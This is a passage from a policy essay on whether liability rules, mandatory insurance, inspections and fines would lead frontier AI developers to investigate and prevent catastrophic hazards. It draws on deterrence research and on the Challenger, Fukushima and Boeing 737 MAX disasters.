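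Suppose the firm that gives the hazard a 1% chance of being real could settle the question with a $50 million inquiry. The inquiry is worth $98 million to society, because it has a 1% chance of leading to a $200 million precaution worth $10 billion, a net gain of $9.8 billion. Under strict liability, a firm that could pay the full $1 trillion would also value the inquiry at $98 million and would order it. The firm with $300 billion would value it at only $28 million, which is less than the inquiry costs, so it would not order it.

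Now suppose a court applies a negligence rule and judges the firm's precautions only by what it knew at the time. If the firm put the chance of a real hazard at 1%, the $200 million precaution was not worth taking, so the firm owes nothing if disaster strikes. An inquiry could only hurt the firm, because there is a 1% chance it would reveal a real hazard and the firm would have to spend $200 million to avoid being negligent. Even a free inquiry therefore costs the firm $2 million on average.

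If the court instead asks whether the firm should have investigated, the incentive reverses. Failing to run the $50 million inquiry is then negligent in itself and exposes the firm to an expected liability of $90 million (1% of 3% of $300 billion). The inquiry and any precaution that follows would cost $52 million on average, so the firm investigates. Two courts could therefore both claim to apply the negligence rule and have opposite effects on what developers choose to learn.

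Courts can also make firms investigate too much. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe an argument by Shavell and Louis Kaplow that negligence can make information worth more to a firm than to society, because an informed firm can do exactly what the standard requires and avoid all liability. For catastrophic risks, too much investigation is probably a lesser worry than too little.

### Whether insurers can correct the distortion

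An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has good reason to make its customers careful, and it may have more money than they do. But a judgment-proof firm, which can't pay in full for the harm it might cause, has little reason to buy a policy. In Shavell's example, if a person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the person would never have borne. The proportion is the same for a developer with $300 billion that might cause $1 trillion of harm. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average result buys no cover.

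A government could make insurance compulsory. Shavell showed that the effect would depend on whether insurers can see how careful their customers are. If an insurer gave the hazard a 5% chance of being real, it would save $500 million on average when a fully insured developer took the $200 million precaution. If the insurer could also check for the precaution, competition would push it to offer most of that saving as a discount, and the developer would take the precaution.

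If the insurer couldn't check how careful the developer was, compulsory cover would make things worse. The developer would pay the same premium either way and would no longer risk its own assets. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care "moral hazard". Shavell's example was an insurer that can't tell how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant.

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to frontier AI. Trout argues that insurers make customers safer overall only when the insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their policies create. Insurers can set premiums by each customer's risk, leave part of every loss with the customer, monitor its conduct, and refuse cover to firms that don't follow certain practices. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

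Trout thinks insurers could help a lot with frontier AI. Developers are racing for market share, many have overconfident founders, and each has too little reason to pay for safety research that its rivals can use for free. The earlier example shows how an insurer could help with the research. Suppose three developers face the same suspected hazard and each values a conclusive inquiry at $28 million. None would pay the $60 million cost alone, but an insurer covering all three could pay once and use the result for each of them.

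Trout doubts that this will happen by default, because ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. He prefers a law that specifically requires catastrophe cover and is designed to create one specialized insurer for the few major developers. Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. The law would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, though it did not fund the research.

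Critics of regulation by insurance also have evidence. Trout cites Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who collected cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability. A monopoly insurer would have no rivals to undercut, but it would depend on a handful of customers, and a mutual insurer would be owned by the firms it was supposed to discipline.

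Insurance can also weaken a firm's motive to investigate its own risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out that a firm that investigates may discover it is one of the dangerous ones and face higher costs, while a firm that stays ignorant can buy cover at a price based on the average. In their model, avoiding the risk of higher costs can be worth more to the firm than choosing precautions better, in which case it would decline even free information. The result applies to firms that dislike risk and can pay for all the harm they cause, so it may matter less for a large developer facing a trillion-dollar liability.

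Even a well-designed mandate would only replace the developer's estimate with the insurer's. If the insurer's estimate were 1%, it would expect to save $100 million from the precaution and would not offer a discount large enough to pay for it. The insurer would have more reason than the developer to investigate because it would have more to lose, but it could not charge for a hazard it had never thought of.

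### Understood, suspected and unrecognized hazards

Sanctions are most useful when the firm understands the hazard, meaning it knows roughly how likely the hazard is and what would reduce it. This is particularly true when others would bear most of the harm. The sanctions must be large and likely enough to outweigh what the firm saves by being careless. If they already are and the firm still fails, a larger fine may not help. Suppose a disorganized developer carries out the precaution only half the times its managers order it. If the developer is sure of the hazard, the order is still worth $1.5 billion to it, so it already has a motive to take the precaution.

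The less a firm suspects a hazard, the less a penalty for causing harm deters it, and competition can weaken the deterrence further. Suppose five developers study similar models and their estimates of the risk average 8%, which would be enough for a typical developer to take a precaution. If the most optimistic developer puts the risk at 4%, it skips the precaution and releases first. Trout calls a version of this the winner's curse. The danger to the public then depends on the least worried developer, which may be less worried only because it has investigated less.

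A regulator can keep the firm's doubts from affecting its choice by requiring the inquiry itself. The firm then compares the cost of the inquiry with the expected fine, *d* × *F*. If the inquiry cost $50 million and the chance of detection were 20%, a fine of $250 million would be enough, whatever the firm expected to find. Officials would have to know that the question was worth asking, but not whether the hazard was real. They would also need some way to tell a serious inquiry from one designed to find nothing.

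A firm doesn't account for a hazard it doesn't recognize. *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2017), a preliminary draft, models an activity that everyone wrongly believes is safe and that later injures someone, who sues. Before the injury, nobody assigns harm any probability, so the right amount of care appears to be zero under either liability rule, and a court would set the standard of care at zero.

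They argue that a negligence rule does better from this point on. A court that applies strict liability orders the firm to pay, so other firms learn that harm is possible but not how likely it is. A court that applies negligence has to announce how much care is now appropriate. In the simplest version of their model, that amount is half the probability of harm times the size of the harm, so other firms can calculate the probability from it. This assumes that the court learns the true probability from the lawsuit. It also requires a first victim, and with AI the first accident might be the catastrophe that the law was supposed to prevent.

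Penalties could still have some effect before then, because a firm may believe that it has missed something without knowing what. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous ability that nobody has imagined. Releasing the model slowly and watching it closely would cost $200 million and, if such an ability exists, would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Given the 10% chance, that precaution is worth $300 million to a firm with $300 billion at stake, so the firm would take it. A developer that put the chance at 5% would value the precaution at only $150 million and would not take it, and it would have no particular test to run that could change its estimate.

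## What studies of inspections and fines have measured

The firm in those calculations knows the size of the fine and its chances of having to pay. Researchers have studied for decades whether real firms behave that way, mostly in cases of price fixing, pollution, nursing homes and workplace injuries. A fine or an inspection could make a firm safer by raising what it expects a breach to cost. It could also remind managers of a duty they had accepted and then neglected, or show them a hazard they had missed. If fines and inspections improve safety mainly by reminding or informing managers, larger fines may add little.

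### The case that companies are easy to deter

In the 1982 paper *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control*, the criminologists John Braithwaite and Gilbert Geis argued that punishment should deter companies better than it deters burglars. They described corporate crimes as calculated risks that people almost never take in a fit of passion. Companies have staff who can estimate the chance of getting caught, which most individual offenders can't do. Executives also have a lot to lose, including their jobs, income and standing in the community. An executive convicted of price fixing is more likely to feel humiliated than a teenager convicted of theft, who may start to see himself as a criminal and may even gain status among his friends.

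Braithwaite and Geis had less faith in fines alone. Ford once paid $7 million for environmental violations, a small sum for a company that had already recovered from losing an estimated $250 million on the Edsel, a car few people bought. They expected bad publicity, days of cross-examination and the disruption of senior managers' work to hurt a company more than a fine.

They also saw convictions as the weak point. After a scaffold collapse killed 51 workers, lawyers for the US workplace safety agency could easily show that the employer had broken safety rules. But they would have needed a computer simulation to show that the violations caused the collapse, and they decided no jury would follow it. California's SB 53 avoids some of this difficulty because the state does not have to prove that a breach harmed anyone.

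Braithwaite and Geis's best evidence came from American coal mines. Congress toughened mine safety law in 1941 and 1969. Each time, spending on enforcement rose considerably and deaths fell sharply. A weak law in 1952 brought no comparable increase in spending and had no effect on deaths. The rate of fatal accidents eventually dropped to less than a quarter of its pre-1941 level, and changes in technology and mine size did not explain the fall. Braithwaite and Geis credited deterrence, but the added spending also paid for inspectors, who may have found dangers that mine managers had overlooked.

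That explanation is less plausible for their other main example. Antitrust prosecutions reduced price fixing among bread makers, although no bread price fixer had ever gone to jail and fines averaged only 0.3% of the firms' annual sales. Lawsuits for triple damages, which tended to follow a conviction, seem to have been the main deterrent. Companies can hardly agree on a price by accident, so this example is close to a pure test of how penalties affect firms that know they are breaking a rule.

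### Whether managers act on expected penalties

Nine years later, Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested the theory and got a disappointing result. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, they interviewed the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes. The homes averaged about 40 employees, and most had no middle managers, so one person could usually decide whether the home complied. The economists' model should have had a good chance of working there.

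Each director estimated how likely the authorities were to find out if a home kept failing six standards, how likely each sanction would then be, and how much it would hurt. The sanctions ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's license or all its federal funding. Braithwaite and Makkai multiplied these estimates to get an expected penalty and compared it with how well the home met 31 federal standards on matters such as health care, privacy and fire safety.

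Directors who expected heavier penalties did not run more compliant homes. The correlation between the total expected penalty and compliance was −0.01 when inspectors rated compliance and 0.02 when directors rated it themselves, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Directors who thought state officials were more likely to detect a breach did run slightly more compliant homes, with a correlation of about 0.1.

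Braithwaite and Makkai made eight further attempts to find conditions under which the deterrence model held. For instance, they looked separately at directors who owned their nursing homes, directors who cared little for the standards, and directors who scored low on a test of emotionality. Expected penalties still made no significant difference to compliance.

Some directors in the study said they were making wild guesses about the probabilities, and many left questions blank. All the homes also faced the same federal sanctions, so Braithwaite and Makkai could only compare directors who feared those sanctions more with directors who feared them less. Compliance might still have fallen if the government had abolished the sanctions.

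A penalty can deter other firms only if they hear about it. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, chose eight serious cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had publicized in 2000. In one, a Kentucky chemical plant had stored fuming sulfuric acid in a tank with cast iron pipes instead of steel ones, and had not inspected the pipes. They corroded, about 24,000 gallons of acid solution escaped, and 1,000 people had to leave their homes. The researchers telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and areas as the eight offenders.

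Only 42% of respondents recognized the case from their own industry, although 89% could recall a fine against some other company. About two-thirds of those who guessed the fine in their industry's case guessed too low by roughly a factor of ten. Still, 63% said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most of these had reviewed their existing programs, and about a third of all the facilities had installed new equipment.

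Fear of being fined does not explain this pattern well. People who expected detection and a fine were no more likely to have acted than people who didn't. People who could describe particular cases of another company being punished were more likely to have acted, and they remembered that company's violation (97%) more often than its punishment (83%).

Thornton and colleagues concluded that news of a penalty mainly reminds well-intentioned firms to check that they are still complying. It also reassures them that rivals who cheat get caught, which the 75% in Chester Bowles's saying supposedly needed to know. The news might teach firms about a risk as well. A manager who heard about the Kentucky leak might check what his own acid pipes were made of, but the survey could not show whether he had forgotten about corrosion or had never known about it. The survey also relied on firms' own accounts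 of what they had done at any time in the past.

*Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* provides evidence for the economists' model. When environmental managers responded to hypothetical scenarios, a larger fine influenced them as much as a more likely one, roughly as the model predicts. Perhaps managers can weigh penalties when a researcher states them, but seldom know the figures in their daily work.

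### What the pooled evidence shows

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, is the largest attempt to combine the evidence. It groups 265 eligible studies by type of intervention, by whether they examined individuals, companies or areas, and by whether they followed those subjects over time. It then averages the results within each group that had enough data.

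Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and none of those four was for punishment alone. Across ten studies of punishment and company offending, the average correlation was 0.083, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18. Punishment may therefore have no effect on offending, or it may reduce it modestly.

Results for regulatory policies, a category that includes inspections, were inconsistent. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a substantial deterrent effect on average, while eighteen correlational studies leaned slightly toward more offending. Simpson and colleagues conjectured that too much regulatory pressure might make some firms defiant.

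Combinations of measures did better, with small but significant effects on both individuals (0.096) and companies (0.114). *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016), a later journal article, drew on 58 studies and again found a consistent effect only for combinations. This could mean that penalties work better alongside inspections and advice, but the averages do not show which measures matter. Simpson and colleagues also found that studies with weaker designs tended to report larger effects, so better research might produce smaller estimates.

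### Workplace inspections

Researchers have unusually good data on inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), because it inspects many workplaces and injuries are common enough to count. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, by Gray and Scholz, analyzed data on 6,842 manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985 and estimated that 10% more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%.

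Gray and Scholz did not think fear of fines explained why firms became safer after being fined. In the economists' model, firms respond to the expected cost of a fine, so doubling the chance of a fine should reduce accidents as much as doubling its size. The two had different effects. Gray and Scholz preferred a model in which managers can attend to only a few problems at once. In this model, as Mendeloff and Gray (2005) describe it, an inspection that finds serious problems may surprise managers and change what they pay attention to. A firm could therefore become safer after a fine without calculating the expected cost of future fines.

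The effect of OSHA inspections on injuries has varied a lot over time. Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*, found that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries that caused lost workdays by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. They could not fully explain the decline. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, studied manufacturing from 1998 to 2005 and concluded that inspections had become more effective again.

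Gray and Mendeloff reported that inspections with penalties also did more good than inspections without them. The fines may not explain the difference, because inspectors impose penalties where they find violations. Plants that received a penalty probably had more to fix, and their managers learned what to fix from the same visit.

Comparing inspected workplaces with others can mislead because OSHA often inspects places where people have recently been hurt, and injury rates may fall after a bad year whether or not anyone visits. Random selection helps with this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that regulators had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces they had not picked. Injuries fell by about 9% after an inspection and the cost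 of injuries fell by 26%, with no detectable harm to sales, jobs or the firms' survival.

This was not quite a randomized trial, because the researchers did not have the list from which officials had drawn the inspected firms. They had to build the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other characteristics. A review by the US Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate for that reason, although injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections.

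The same researchers later studied a larger federal program in which OSHA used lotteries to choose which especially dangerous workplaces to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

The analysis the researchers had planned in advance gave a weaker result. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the organization that supported the work, puts the reduction at 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, in a sample of 13,251 workplaces. The p-value was 0.07, narrowly missing the usual standard for statistical significance. The estimated reduction is probably too low, because OSHA also inspected 24% of the comparison workplaces within the next three years. An inspection cost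 OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent between $1,400 and $4,300 to prevent each serious injury, depending on which estimate is right and not counting what employers spent.

The lotteries are good evidence that inspections work but poor evidence of why, because an inspected workplace got a reminder, some free advice and possibly a penalty. According to Johnson and colleagues, the inspector told managers that their injury rate was relatively high, walked around looking for hazards, and then discussed any violations and the strengths and weaknesses of the firm's safety program. If there were violations, a citation and usually a fine arrived a few weeks later, and OSHA often reduced the fine if the firm fixed the problem at once. The Daily Herald reported that, after the California study, Toffel said the team wanted more data to see exactly how inspections reduce injuries.

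### Publicizing violations

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases about serious violators to local newspapers and trade publications. It did this only when the fines reached a cutoff, which Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) gives as $40,000. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA would issue a press release only about the first. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this cutoff to measure how the publicity affected other workplaces.

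Duke's Sanford School, where Johnson works, reports that one press release could improve compliance at other facilities by 73%. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to get the same improvement. He also found fewer injuries.

Johnson's result supports the idea that firms respond to expected costs more strongly than the other results do, but the cost came mostly from outside the government. His evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Some employers may also have learned about a hazard from the press release, which described the violations. An article by the American Economic Association warns that publicity may work less well as unions and local newspapers decline.

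### What carries over to frontier AI

The studies of inspections measure harms that happen often. Even with more than 13,000 workplaces, the planned analysis of OSHA's lotteries could not quite rule out chance. If five frontier developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, there would be about one catastrophe every 20 years on average, and it would take generations of records to tell whether fines had cut the risk in half.

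Regulators could measure whether AI developers comply, for example whether they run the safety tests they promised. OSHA's researchers could check whether inspections reduced injuries, but an AI regulator would have to assume that the promised tests make a catastrophe less likely. That assumption is weakest for the hazards that developers understand least.

Enforcement is easier when there are only a handful of firms. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) reports that OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. A regulator with the legal power and enough skilled staff could visit every frontier developer several times a year. News of a penalty would also spread more reliably than it did among Thornton's respondents; every frontier developer presumably knows, for example, that California has sued OpenAI.

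It is less clear how strongly such large companies would react. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005) reports that, in interviews with managers at electroplating and chemical firms, small and medium-sized firms worried about deterrence far more than large ones did. Gray and Mendeloff found that inspections had larger effects in smaller plants. But companies with at least 100 employees were more likely than smaller ones to tell Thornton and colleagues that they had acted on news of a penalty.

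Years of sustained enforcement may matter more than any single fine. The managers whom Gunningham and colleagues interviewed cared much more about the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement than about particular penalties. By then, the United States had been seriously enforcing its environmental laws for more than 25 years, and Thornton and colleagues caution that individual penalties may matter more when a program is new. The first few penalties under the AI laws could therefore have an unusually large influence on whether developers take the rules seriously.

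Reminders seem likely to work on frontier developers too. A developer that has published a safety framework has already accepted certain duties, but a busy team can forget some of them. If a state fined one company for skipping a promised test, lawyers at the others would probably check their own records soon after, though those checks would not reveal dangers that their frameworks had never mentioned.

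Publicity might be even more effective than it was for OSHA if developers fear losing skilled researchers who could easily work elsewhere. But researchers would leave only if they thought the breach was serious, and they may share their managers' mistaken belief that a model is harmless.

The teaching effect is the hardest to reproduce in AI inspections. An OSHA inspector knows what has injured people at thousands of other workplaces, so she can spot a hazard that is new to a particular factory. An AI inspector would have no comparable record. She could still tell one developer about a flaw she had seen in another's test environment, if confidentiality rules allowed.

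## Whether past industrial disasters came from violation or misunderstanding

Frontier AI has too short a history to show how it would cause disasters, so the best evidence comes from older industries. After a plane crash or a nuclear accident, investigators can often work out from memos, test results and testimony what people knew and when. They can then ask whether anyone broke a rule, and whether the threat of a heavier penalty would have changed their decisions.

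### Errors, violations and complexity

In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason divided unsafe acts into errors and violations. People make errors when they fail to do what they planned or follow a bad plan. For example, a pilot might pull the wrong lever, forget a step on a checklist, or correctly carry out a procedure that doesn't suit the emergency. People commit violations when they deliberately depart from a rule or safe practice, usually without wanting to hurt anyone. Reason thought errors came mostly from problems with information and violations mostly from motives, attitudes and workplace norms. Penalties may therefore prevent some violations by changing people's motives, but they can't give people information they lack.

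Industrial disasters often involve both violation and misunderstanding. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators broke the rules by switching off safety systems, but they also badly misunderstood how the reactor would behave at low power. Violations can also become routine. If workers take the same shortcut every day and nothing happens, they may come to think it is safe, and their supervisors may no longer count it as a violation.

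For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 British accident reports, looking at the years before each accident. He concluded that disasters usually have an "incubation period", when problems that contradict people's beliefs about their safety build up and nobody connects them. People may focus on a more familiar danger, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or each know only part of the story. Turner also found that organizations sometimes ignored safety regulations they considered out of date, so he did not think disasters came from ignorance alone. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, summarizes the later edition of his book as arguing that disasters arise from a lack of knowledge at some point.

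One of Turner's main cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Local officials had warned the National Coal Board in writing years earlier. No law specifically governed the stability of such heaps, and the Coal Board had no policy on them. The official inquiry blamed "not villains, but decent men, led astray by foolishness or by ignorance".

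The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some disasters follow from the way a system is built. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel misled operators into thinking the valve had closed. They believed the reactor had too much cooling water and cut the flow. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable, even if rare, in systems whose parts can interact in unexpected ways and whose failures spread too fast for anyone to step in.

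If Perrow is right about a technology, larger fines will not make it safe, so society must redesign it or do without it. But he thought most accidents had simpler causes, such as the failure of a single part or managers who did not try very hard to prevent harm.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through one of the joints. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch.

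The sociologist Diane Vaughan changed her mind about the cause of the Challenger disaster after studying interviews, hearing transcripts and an archive of more than 200,000 documents. She had first thought that managers put their schedule ahead of people's lives. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalled that the presidential commission's report made it look as if "amoral, calculating managers" had been responsible.

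In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, a 1998 summary of her research, Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". The commission that investigated the disaster had accused managers of breaking rules about reporting safety concerns to their superiors, but she found that they had followed NASA's rules.

Vaughan attributed the decision to what she called the "normalization of deviance". Engineers had not expected any damage to the booster joints. When damage appeared on some early flights, they investigated it, found what looked like a local cause, fixed it, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Most flights came back with no booster damage, which seemed to confirm their judgment. When worse damage appeared on a later flight, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Each decision seemed reasonable,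 but over several years the engineers and managers came to accept damage that would have alarmed them at the start.

NASA's budget problems affected these judgments too. The agency had promised Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by flying often, so stopping flights for long tests was expensive. Vaughan thought this pressure influenced how engineers and managers saw the risk before they consciously weighed it. Senior officials could not easily correct their judgments, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and reviewers knew little about the boosters beyond what the booster team told them.

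The night before the Challenger launch, 34 people at three sites joined a teleconference. NASA managers found errors in Thiokol's charts and challenged its engineers unusually harshly. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer privately, and their managers overruled the engineers. When Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching, people at the other sites did not know that its engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people there had been expecting a cancellation.

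The engineers also had better evidence than they realized. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers charted temperature against booster damage for all the earlier launches and found a clear relationship. The booster team had the same data but had never made that chart.

Vaughan's critics thought she had excused people who deserved blame. Allinson attacked her in a review, *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, for treating the launch as a product of bureaucratic routine and the disaster as inevitable. Perrow objected that her emphasis on culture hid the use of power, since managers had overruled engineers who told them not to launch. Critics could also point to a July 1985 memo in which Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned that a failed joint could cost lives.

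Vaughan's documents are strong evidence that the managers did not think they were breaking rules, but weaker evidence that their judgment was reasonable. NASA's rules normally required engineers to show that a launch was safe, but Boisjoly later said he and his colleagues felt they were being asked to prove it was unsafe. Managers can follow every procedure and still demand much stronger evidence of danger than of safety.

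A larger penalty probably would not have stopped the Challenger launch. No regulator was going to fine NASA, a government agency, and losing a shuttle and its crew was already about the worst thing that could happen to it. Thiokol's contract penalized it for a catastrophic failure, and it gave up $10 million in fees after the accident. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage but not a catastrophe. The one exception said nothing during the call because NASA's customs limited who could speak. A rule protecting him if he spoke up might have done more good than a fine for staying silent.

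NASA's later history supports this view. The publisher's description of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015) refers to a similar decision process before the loss of Columbia in 2003. The Challenger disaster had cost NASA far more than any plausible fine would have, yet the agency later accepted damage from falling insulating foam in much the same way.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off the coast of Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water reached up to about 15 meters above sea level and knocked out nearly all the plant's emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

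The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had officially assumed that a tsunami there would not exceed about 6 meters. But in 2002 a government earthquake panel had said that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench. When TEPCO's engineers applied this to Fukushima in 2008, they calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 meters, while the main reactor buildings stood 10 meters above the sea.

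The engineers took the 15.7-meter result to Sakae Muto, a senior TEPCO executive, who decided to ask a civil engineering society to study the method before the company built any defenses. A year later, a government seismologist, Yukinobu Okamura, asked at an official meeting why TEPCO's safety review had ignored evidence of an enormous tsunami in the year 869. TEPCO did not tell the regulator about the 15.7-meter result until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

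The parliamentary inquiry found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. TEPCO also had an estimate of how high a tsunami could be, though it did not know that a giant wave was coming, and the size of the earthquake surprised many seismologists. Other plant owners had prepared better. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicenter, stood on higher ground because its planners had taken past tsunamis seriously. The owner of the Tokai plant, farther south, had recently raised a wall around its seawater pumps after the local government published a new tsunami estimate.

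Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, whose chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. beSpacific's *Report* reproduces the commission's conclusions, which blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission thought the root causes lay more in organizations and regulation than in any individual's competence. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission also described the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator as "regulatory capture".

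TEPCO broke no obvious rule. The regulator had asked operators to review their plants against new earthquake guidelines, but it let TEPCO take years to finish. It had also told operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, and had asked them to help write the justification for this. A regulator this accommodating was unlikely to punish TEPCO for moving slowly.

Larger penalties for causing a disaster would probably have made little difference. Japanese law already gave nuclear operators unlimited liability for accidents, even without proof of fault. TEPCO had also faced serious enforcement after admitting in 2002 that it had falsified safety records, and all 17 of its reactors were offline for a time in 2003. The scandal gave the company strong reasons to keep honest inspection records, but it did not lead it to build a higher seawall five years later.

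A fine for missing a deadline to deal with the 15.7-meter estimate might have worked better, since it would have made waiting expensive, but it still might not have prevented the meltdowns. Japan's Supreme Court rejected claims against the government in 2022, reasoning that a seawall based on the estimate would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. Watertight doors or a backup generator on a hill might have prevented the meltdowns, but a company that wanted only to satisfy the regulator could well have chosen the wall.

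### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both cases, a faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high. Software called MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight, while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's new, larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions. The most detailed account of what the company knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after receiving about 600,000 pages of records. It describes several warnings inside Boeing:

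- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.
- In 2015, an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing still delivered the plane with MCAS relying on one sensor at a time.
- In 2016, an employee raised concerns about how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly.

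The employees who raised the later concerns were "authorized representatives", whom Boeing paid but who were supposed to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee found that they did not pass the concerns on to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they felt undue pressure.

Boeing also had a reason to play down MCAS. It was competing with Airbus to sell a more efficient plane and wanted airlines' existing 737 pilots to be able to fly it without expensive simulator training. Minutes from a 2013 meeting record a warning that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing about the change. The committee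 could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

The design of MCAS seems to have been mostly a misjudgment. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it quickly, and the committee found that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Fortune's *Boeing pleads guilty to fraud in fatal 737 Max crashes* (2024) reports that after the crashes, Boeing made the system weaker and had it compare two sensors. This fix was simple enough that Boeing could have used it from the start if its managers had thought the danger was serious.

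After MCAS behaved wildly in a simulator in November 2016, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, told a colleague that he had "lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors alleged that what began as a misunderstanding became deliberate deception when he kept the truth from the FAA. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane had met FAA regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the regulations were flawed. It did find that some requirements had not been met. MCAS violated Boeing's own design guidelines. Boeing also knowingly delivered planes on which the warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work, although the acting head of the FAA said the approved design required a working one. But no rule required Boeing to report the 10-second test.

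#### The criminal case

In January 2021, the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, according to the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Boeing admitted responsibility for the employees' acts and avoided a trial by signing a $2.5 billion agreement. AVweb's *Boeing Agrees to Pay $2.5 Billion In DOJ Settlement* reports that only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty and that most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Prosecutors decided that the misconduct was not widespread and that an independent monitor was unnecessary, according to PubKGroup.

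Boeing's behavior after 2021 was a test of escalating penalties. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. That May, the Department of Justice found that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement by failing to set up a proper program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and made further reforms.

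O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He said he had no power to refuse, although in his view the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment (Fortune, 2025). The appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026, and its ruling became final in June (Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*). The case therefore ended without a criminal conviction, even though Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement that spared it a trial.

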